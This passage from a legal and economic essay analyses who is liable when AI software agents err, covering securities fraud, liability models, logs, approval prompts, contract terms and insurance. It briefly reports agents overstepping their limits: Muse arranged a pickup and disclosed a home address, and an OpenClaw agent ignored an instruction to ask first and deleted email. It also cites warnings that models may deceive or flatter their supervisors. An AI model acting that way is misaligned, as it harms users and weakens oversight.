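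A broader theory would pool what different employees know. Suppose an accounts clerk knows that revenue was $80 million but hasn't read the post, while a marketing assistant has read the post but doesn't know the revenue. Neither knows that the statement is false, but their combined knowledge shows that it is.

Courts have mostly rejected this kind of pooling in securities cases. In *Jackson v. Abernathy*, a case about two companies that made surgical gowns, the Second Circuit required a connection between the employees who knew of the problem and the companies' statements (Proskauer, *Corporate scienter requires link between employees with knowledge and the alleged misstatements*). The table shows how the approaches might apply to the agent's post.

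| Approach | The clerk knew the revenue and the assistant saw the post | The finance chief saw the false post and left it up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule in the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits | No scienter | Doubtful, unless she was responsible for the post |
| Sixth Circuit's broader rule | No scienter | Probably scienter |
| Second Circuit's required connection | No scienter | Probably scienter if she oversees announcements |
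| Full pooling of knowledge | Perhaps scienter | Probably scienter |

The objection to pooling employees' knowledge is that it turns poor communication into fraud, since large companies always have employees who know things their colleagues don't. The best argument for pooling is that a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping its spokespeople ignorant. A software agent makes that easier, because it can make the company's statements without any executive looking at the figures.

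The agent may also have had both facts. Suppose its log shows that it read a figure of $80 million in the company's accounts and then posted $100 million. Pooling employees' knowledge would not include what a program had read, and treating the log as proof of the company's intent would require something like Gervais and Nay's test. The log is better evidence that the company could easily have caught the error.

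Erickson (2024) argues that none of the existing approaches deters fraud as well as it could, and proposes basing a company's scienter on its structure. This test might suit software agents, because a court could look at how the company organised its announcements instead of searching for one guilty employee. But a badly designed approval process can be an honest mistake, so courts would need a high standard to keep the test from becoming a negligence rule.

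### False registration statements

Investors have a much easier claim if the false figure appears in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material misstatement even if it was careful. The Supreme Court has called this liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". The company can still defend itself by showing that the buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the loss.

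If the manufacturer had sold new shares at $20 using the false revenue figure, it would not matter whether an executive or a software agent had written the figure. An investor who bought 1,000 of those shares could recover up to $3,000 without proving scienter if they were worth $17 when she sued.

Under section 11, directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. A director who approved a draft written by software without reading it would struggle to show this, so her carelessness could make her liable, even though it might be her best defence under Rule 10b-5.

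Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, calls section 11 a negligence standard, which is accurate for directors and underwriters but not for issuers. Choudhuri proposes a sliding scale of liability for AI. Issuers, underwriters and experts would be strictly liable if they prepared a registration statement with autonomous AI and no meaningful safeguards. This would change little for issuers, who already face near-strict liability, but a lot for underwriters. If AI only helped to draft routine disclosures under close supervision, investors would still have to prove scienter. The unreviewed revenue post falls between these two examples, so the scale would need a clearer rule for it.

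Section 11 also covers only investors who can trace their shares to the registration statement. Kasner, Musoff and colleagues explain in *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch* that the Supreme Court confirmed this in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), and that the Ninth Circuit later refused to accept statistical analysis as a substitute for tracing. An investor who bought on the stock exchange, where old and new shares are mixed, may therefore be unable to sue under Section 11.

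Parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act let the SEC sue over misleading offers or sales of securities by proving only negligence. The SEC might use them if the manufacturer was selling shares when its agent posted the false figure. Private investors generally can't sue under these provisions.

### Nate's hidden workers

Companies may also have a reason to present human work as the work of software. Nate was a shopping app that let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were secretly completing them by hand.

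On 9 April 2025 prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The same day the SEC sued him under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a) of the Securities Act. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), he raised more than $42 million. The agency wants civil penalties, repayment of his gains and a ban on his serving as a company officer or director.

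According to the SEC's (2025) complaint, an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. He replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, and more than 99 per cent of the time for the customers and sites Nate was targeting. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order. In June 2021 an employee told him on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Prosecutors put it at "effectively zero percent".

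A customer buying trainers through an app might not care whether a person or a program placed the order, as long as the trainers arrived, but an investor would, because human labour becomes expensive as the app grows. If each order takes a worker five minutes, a million orders require about 83,000 hours of work, or about 4,200 if 95 per cent of them are automated.

The complaint also answers the questions that are difficult in the revenue example. It alleges that Saniger had "ultimate authority" over the slides he used to pitch the company in 2021, which is the *Janus* test for a maker. It cites the Slack message as evidence of what he knew. His 2020 reply was more hedged, since he gave the 93 to 97 per cent figure on the assumption that Nate's users represented "the entire world". A defence lawyer could call that a projection, but the investor had asked about the failure rate "today".

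Saniger allegedly did more than make false statements. The SEC says he kept engineers on standby during product demonstrations and gave them a list of important investors whose orders they should complete promptly. Prosecutors allege that he also restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told people the data was a trade secret. Staging a demonstration could be a deceptive scheme under parts (a) and (c) even if he said nothing false during it.

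In autumn 2021 Nate began using simple bots for some purchases, although Saniger had told investors that it did not rely on bots. The alleged deception then concerned the use of bots as well as human involvement, and a log that recorded only "human" or "automated" would not have shown the part about bots.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty to the charges. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reported in June that he was free on a $250,000 bond, with a status conference in the criminal case set for 5 November. The law firm calls the prosecution the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. In a similar case about ordinary trading software, a California federal jury convicted Japheth Dillman, a founder of the cryptocurrency company Block Bits, in August 2026 of deceiving investors by falsely claiming that its automatic trading platform was running, according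 to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. His co-founder testified against him.

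## How do these rules affect developers, deployers and users?

Nate's founder allegedly passed off human work as software because investors would pay more for software. Liability rules can create similar temptations. If a rule makes people liable for what their software agents do, they have a reason to say that no agent was involved. If a developer owes nothing when the facts are unknown, it has little reason to record them. Rules also affect how much care people take before anything goes wrong, and this effect interests economists most.

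The standard analysis is Shavell's *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985), which uses a theoretical model to compare how different ways of handling doubt about causation affect people's incentives to reduce risk. One of its examples is a case of lung cancer that might have been caused by medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant. Making liability depend on a threshold, such as a 50 per cent probability of causation, can distort those incentives. A company whose probability is always below the threshold never pays, however many people it hurts, while a company that is always above it also pays for harm it didn't cause.

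### A worked example

Suppose a user shares a heating account with her software agent, and turning the heating off in a frost causes a flood that costs a neighbour $100,000. In any year, the agent and the user each have a 2 per cent chance of causing such an accident. The records do not show which of them turned the heating off.

The developer could spend $600 per user per year on a precaution, such as better testing, that would cut the agent's rate to 1 per cent. Among 100 users, this would prevent one accident a year on average, saving $1,000 in expected harm per user. The precaution is clearly worth taking, but whether the developer takes it depends on what the developer would otherwise have to pay.

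| Rule when nobody knows who caused the accident | Expected payments without the precaution | Expected payments with it | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays if its agent more likely than not caused the accident | $0 | $0 | No |
| It pays a fixed 50 per cent of every accident | $2,000 | $1,500 | No |
| It pays a share recalculated from the true rates | $2,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
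| It pays for every accident | $4,000 | $3,000 | Yes |

Under the ordinary civil standard, the developer never pays damages, because the chance that its agent caused a given accident is exactly 50 per cent and liability requires more than that. The precaution would reduce the chance to one in three, but it would not save the developer any damages.

Under a fixed half share, the developer gets only half the benefit of the precaution, so it would have to spend $600 to save itself $500. The share still seems fair, and before the precaution it makes the developer pay exactly the cost of the accidents its agent causes.

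If the court recalculates the share when the agent becomes safer, the developer's share falls from one half to one third. The developer then pays a third of $3,000, saving the full $1,000, so it takes the precaution. But the court has to know the agent's true accident rate, and the developer probably has the best data on it. If the court kept using 50 per cent after the improvement, the result would be the same as under the fixed share. This rule therefore gives the developer a reason to run tests that it can show to a judge.

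Making the developer pay for every accident also works, and the court doesn't need to estimate anything. But the developer then pays for the user's mistakes too, so the user has less reason to be careful.

The more-likely-than-not rule can also lead developers to take too much care. Suppose the agent's accident rate starts at 2.5 per cent and the user's stays at 2 per cent. The agent is the likelier cause, so the developer pays for every accident, or $4,500 per user. Cutting the agent's rate by one percentage point makes the user the likelier cause, and the developer's payments fall to zero. The developer would therefore spend up to $4,500 per user on a precaution that prevents $1,000 of harm.

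### Would the developer keep a log?

Now suppose the developer can keep a perfect interaction log at no cost. With the log, it pays only for accidents its agent caused. Its expected payments are $2,000 without the precaution and $1,000 with it, so it takes the precaution and its total cost is $1,600.

| Rule without a log | Developer's lowest total cost without a log | Total cost with a log | Its preference |
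|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $1,600 | No log |
| Fixed 50 per cent share | $2,000 | $1,600 | Log |
| Recalculated share | $1,600 | $1,600 | Indifferent |
| Every accident | $3,600 | $1,600 | Log |

Under the more-likely-than-not rule, a log would cost the developer $1,600 a year for each user and bring no benefit. If the developer had to pay for every accident, the same log would save it $2,000, because the developer could prove which accidents the user caused.

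A presumption against developers that have no log would move them from the top row to the bottom one, even if courts didn't apply it every time. A developer that skips both the log and the precaution pays $4,000 if courts always apply the presumption, and $1,600 if they apply it in 40 per cent of accidents. Above 40 per cent, keeping the log is cheaper. The EU's presumptions against manufacturers that withhold evidence also encourage them to keep logs, at least where a claimant gets as far as asking for the records.

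### What the model assumes

These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that every victim sues, lawsuits cost nothing, and the developer cares only about its average costs. They also depend on the accident rates being known, the user's rate staying at 2 per cent whatever she might have to pay, and the developer being liable even if it was not careless.

Under a negligence rule, the claimant's position is even worse than the first table suggests, because he has to show that the missing precaution caused his loss. The precaution would have prevented half of the agent's accidents, which is a quarter of all the accidents. Even a log showing that the agent turned off the heating would raise the probability that the precaution would have prevented his loss to only 50 per cent, and he needs more than that. To win, he would need a log that also shows how the mistake happened.

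The last rule has a drawback if the user can take care too. Suppose she could also spend $600, perhaps on a frost alarm, to cut her own rate from 2 to 1 per cent. If the developer pays for every accident, she saves nothing by buying the alarm, and accidents and precautions cost $3,600 in total. With a log, each of them pays for their own accidents, so both take precautions and the total falls to $3,200. A court could try to get the same result without a log by reducing the developer's payment when the user was careless, but it would need to know what she did.

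Liability also gives defendants much less reason to take precautions if they can't pay. Economists call such defendants judgment-proof, and a later survey of accident law by Shavell treats this as a separate problem. Suppose the developer is a start-up that can pay only $50,000 of each $100,000 claim. Even if it is liable for every accident, the $600 precaution reduces its payments only from $2,000 to $1,500, so it doesn't take the precaution. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium. A $1,000 reduction would make the precaution worthwhile, while a flat premium would remove even the $500 saving.

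### Where companies run their agents

Nobody appears to have measured whether liability rules have changed how companies build software agents. The evidence so far consists of products, contracts and a few incidents, and most of it has more than one possible explanation.

The biggest consumer agents launched since the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's Comet, including OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse assistant, run in the cloud. Wilson Sonsini's advice after the ruling, to avoid direct connections to websites, should have pushed agents onto users' own devices. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse has a dedicated computer with its own browser and keeps working after people close the app.

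Both companies had surely designed most of this before the August ruling, so these launches are weak evidence about its effect. They still suggest that the advantages of running an agent in the cloud outweigh the extra legal risk, at least for very large companies.

Following the advice could also make agents less safe. A separate program, Sentinel, runs alongside Muse and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. A developer could build something similar for a laptop, but it would control less of the machine, and the user could alter the records. If courts treat control over the machine as a sign that the developer is the visitor, they will discourage some useful safeguards as well as intrusive control.

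In the model, a developer facing the ordinary burden of proof avoids keeping logs. Muse doesn't fit that prediction, since Meta promises users an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. The model leaves out developers' need for logs to fix faults and win customers' trust. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a log can help a company prove that the user authorised the agent. That gives a developer a strong reason to record the user's instructions and approvals, but a much weaker one to record warnings that its own system ignored.

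Privacy protections can also reduce the available evidence. Meta announced a version of Muse whose data and conversations would be encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta could not read them. This would benefit users' privacy, but in a dispute over the printers, the user would control the best evidence of what she had asked for, and the developer could truthfully say it had none. A presumption against developers without readable logs would penalise this design unless courts made an exception.

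### Approval prompts

Asking the user to approve an important step can prevent mistakes, and it also creates a record that she agreed. A developer may care more about having that record than about preventing mistakes.

Suppose developers pay for their agents' accidents. The heating agent's developer can add a prompt that says "Allow heating changes?" at almost no cost. Most people click "yes" without thinking, so the prompt prevents only one in ten of the agent's accidents and reduces expected harm by $200. But if courts treat the click as the user's own decision, the developer's expected payments fall from $2,000 to zero. The developer then no longer has any reason to spend $600 on the precaution that would prevent five times as much harm.

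Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried that people who must approve every small action will start to do so reflexively, which can undermine safety. Muse therefore asks for approval before more sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks if the user has authorised them before. Permission can be limited to one task, service, transaction or period.

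When an agent asks for permission less often, each permission covers more, and people may not realise how much. In late September, Matt Robb used Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that a standing message setting had allowed this, although Robb expected Muse to ask again before a visit. Robb was out when the buyer arrived at his Toronto building, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes before leaving without the keyboard.

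Nobody lost much, but the dispute over authority would be the same if the visitor had been a burglar. Robb had allowed Muse to answer messages, and sellers arrange pickups in messages. But Meta said Muse checks with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and giving a stranger one's home address seems at least as sensitive. Sood reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

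Courts could reduce the incentive to shift blame by looking at what a prompt displayed. A click on "Order 1,000 printers for $200,000?" is good evidence that the owner accepted the quantity, but a click on "Continue with purchase?" is poor evidence of that. Courts could also use the developer's own data. If the data showed that the owner had approved her last 800 requests in about a second each, the developer had reason to know that its prompts weren't working as a safeguard.

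### Terms of service

Developers can also assign responsibility by contract. Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, version dated 13 November) makes users responsible for the actions dots take and the content dots share on their behalf. Users must also set clear instructions and limits, and provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". They are responsible for transactions, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, an automated record of changes to the terms, shows that OpenAI added the section in autumn 2026, around the time it launched dots.

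The section doesn't distinguish between a dot that follows instructions and one that exceeds them, so between OpenAI and the printer owner, the owner would probably be responsible for the order for 1,000. She has a better argument if an intruder steered the dot, since it is hard to see how that would be "on your behalf". If she follows the instruction to contact the bank, she also takes the dispute to a business that has neither the dot's log nor any control over its design.

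The seller and the flooded neighbour never agreed to these terms, so they can still sue the developer in tort. In California, the developer can't defend itself by saying that its agent acted autonomously. But a term like this could help the developer argue that the user was responsible for watching the agent.

Websites use similar terms to protect themselves from other companies' agents. Unity, which makes software for game developers, holds customers responsible in its *Terms of Service* for any AI agent that uses their account or credentials. It treats an agent's breach of the terms as the customer's own, so it doesn't need to know which of them acted. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that after Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it made human users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

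*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) starts from the economic idea that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. This is often the developer, because users may be unable to detect a defect and can't fix it if they do. Developers object that they can't predict how people will use their agents, so they would be accepting a risk of unknown size. The paper proposes that companies and users divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable without one.

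That works for a hospital that can negotiate with its supplier, but consumers who tap "accept" don't negotiate, and accident victims aren't party to the contract. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that providers often use their terms to limit remedies further, through arbitration, bans on class actions and caps on damages. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might find a term that puts all responsibility on users unconscionable and refuse to enforce it. No court appears to have ruled yet on such a term for a consumer agent.

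Regulators sometimes get terms changed faster than courts do. Meta revised Muse's terms in talks with Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) before launching it there in November, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA did not say which clauses had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new terms treat unwanted purchases differently.

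Some companies compete by offering buyers protection. Eligible purchases that Muse makes through Link, a payment service from Stripe, come with free returns and a return guarantee. A return guarantee is useful when it is unclear who placed an order, because the buyer doesn't have to explain who did. It may well help someone with one unwanted printer more than a right to sue would, but probably not someone with hundreds of them.

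### Indemnities and caps for businesses

Businesses that deploy agents are less able to blame the software. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells them they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that British consumer law applies to agents' conduct as it does to people's, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's global annual turnover. A shop that wrongly refuses refunds therefore faces the same liability whether its staff or its software refused them.

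A deployer can try to recover the cost from its supplier. The law firm Baker Botts suggests that businesses negotiate the right to audit an AI supplier, as well as an indemnity (a promise to cover their losses) for regulatory action and third-party claims. It compares deploying an agent to hiring an employee with authority to sign contracts. The comparison has some legal basis. Gabison and Xian argue that a business could be negligent in selecting an agent unsuited to the task or in supervising it afterwards.

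Standard terms offer much less than Baker Botts recommends. The indemnity OpenAI describes for customers of its API and enterprise products covers claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. It would not cover a mistaken order, and OpenAI excludes test versions of its products from all indemnities.

Coverage under the indemnity can also depend on who wrote the text, because OpenAI excludes output that someone has modified. Suppose an employee edits a model's draft of a product description, and the version the company publishes copies a rival's. The company would want to show that the model wrote the whole copied passage, while OpenAI would want to show that the employee changed it. If nobody kept the draft, the company may be unable to prove that the indemnity applies.

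A supplier's terms may also limit the damages customers can recover from it. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary, reports that business customers can recover no more than they paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits. A company that paid $6,000 for its agents in that period could recover at most $6,000 for the $198,000 printer mistake. In the heating model, such a cap has the same effect as the developer being unable to pay.

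### Insurance

Businesses usually buy liability insurance for losses they can't pass on. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available in the standard wording that many American insurers use. They allow an insurer to remove cover for bodily injury, property damage or defamation arising from generative AI. Other insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI errors. It is too early to say how many businesses have lost cover because of the exclusions.

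If an insurance policy excludes AI errors, the policyholder has a reason to say that a person made the mistake. In American law, the policyholder generally has to prove that a loss falls within the policy, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Suppose a landlord's employee and its software agent are equally likely to have turned off the heating. If the landlord's general policy excludes AI errors, the insurer has to pay because it can't prove that the agent was responsible. If the landlord had only a policy for AI errors, it would get nothing, because it would have to prove that the agent was responsible and couldn't.

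A log could therefore cause a business to lose its insurance cover. If the landlord has only the general policy, it is better off with a shared password and no record of who used it. Insurers could respond by requiring separate credentials and logs as a condition of cover, or by excluding claims whenever an agent had access to the account, though both responses are predictions. The exclusion would remove the need to determine who acted, but it would also leave human mistakes uninsured.

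### How long to keep the records

A log helps only if it still exists when the dispute begins. In most American states, a seller of goods has four years to sue for breach of contract, so a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days will usually have none left to show. Keeping every log is also risky, because old conversations can leak and the other side can demand them in a lawsuit.

Lawmakers can require records directly. According to Baker Botts, California rules that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep records of automated hiring decisions for four years. An employer has to keep the records even if it expects them to do it more harm than good. The rules don't help someone like the printer owner, whose dispute isn't about employment.

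### People who take the blame

*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Their caution may be sensible when the terms make users responsible for whatever their agents do. But over 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within about six weeks of its launch, so distrust evidently doesn't stop people from trying agents for some purposes.

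Users control some important risks because they choose the instructions, the spending limit and whether to save a payment card. But they control very little of what happens between the instruction and the result, and an agent's account of its own work can mislead them. Gabison and Xian warn that models may flatter or deceive the people supposed to supervise them, which makes a duty of oversight harder to fulfil.

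Even experts can lose control of an agent. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and then watched it delete data. She publicly called this a rookie mistake, although the agent had ignored her one safeguard, an instruction to ask before acting. An ordinary user might accept the blame just as readily.

This is a mild version of Elish's "moral crumple zone". In the Uber case, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen a system that depended on a bored person reacting in seconds. Courts have not yet decided how far consumer agents raise the same problem. A fair test would be whether the user had a realistic chance to stop the harmful step, including enough time and information to recognise it.

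### Choosing whom to blame

People have good reasons to lie about who acted, but the more useful lie varies from rule to rule.

| Who is making the claim? | Convenient claim | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer who regrets an order | She mistyped it | She may have a right to cancel that doesn't cover her agent's errors |
| A customer of a shop that bans agents | She clicked everything herself | The ban applies only to software |
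| A business whose insurance excludes AI | An employee did it | The exclusion doesn't apply |
| A trader accused of manipulation | The program chose the tactic | She may have lacked intent |
| A start-up seeking investors | Software does the work | Automated businesses look more profitable |

The rules clearly create these incentives, but evidence that people act on them is patchy. Lawyers have already tried to use doubts about AI in court. In 2023, Tesla declined to confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about Autopilot were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of faked videos. The judge objected that this argument would let any famous person disown their public statements.

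Lying about who acted is risky partly because a single event can lead to several disputes. The printer owner might tell the seller that she mistyped the order and tell her bank that a hijacked agent placed it. Either could then use what she told the other against her. A business that tells its insurer that an employee was responsible will find it hard to seek an indemnity from the agent's developer.

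Companies can also let people believe that an agent acted when a person did. In September, Reuters' *Meta Testing a 'Human Concierge' For Its New Personal AI Agent, Muse* (2026) reported that contractors were handling some of Muse's phone calls. Users can ask Muse to call American businesses, for example to book a haircut or get a quote. Meta's earlier assistant, M, similarly relied on people a decade ago, as Siegler notes in *Meta Muse is People* (2026). According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), the Muse test covered half of Meta's employees, who could opt out, and one call ended with a racist remark.

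If a hairdresser sued over a remark like that, the user would believe that software had made it, and her audit trail might show only that Muse had made a call. If the speaker was a contractor, the hairdresser could sue him and perhaps the business that employed him, with no need to extend employment law to a program. The user would also have a strong argument, but only if she found out about the contractor, that a term making her responsible for her agent shouldn't cover a stranger whom Meta had put on the call.
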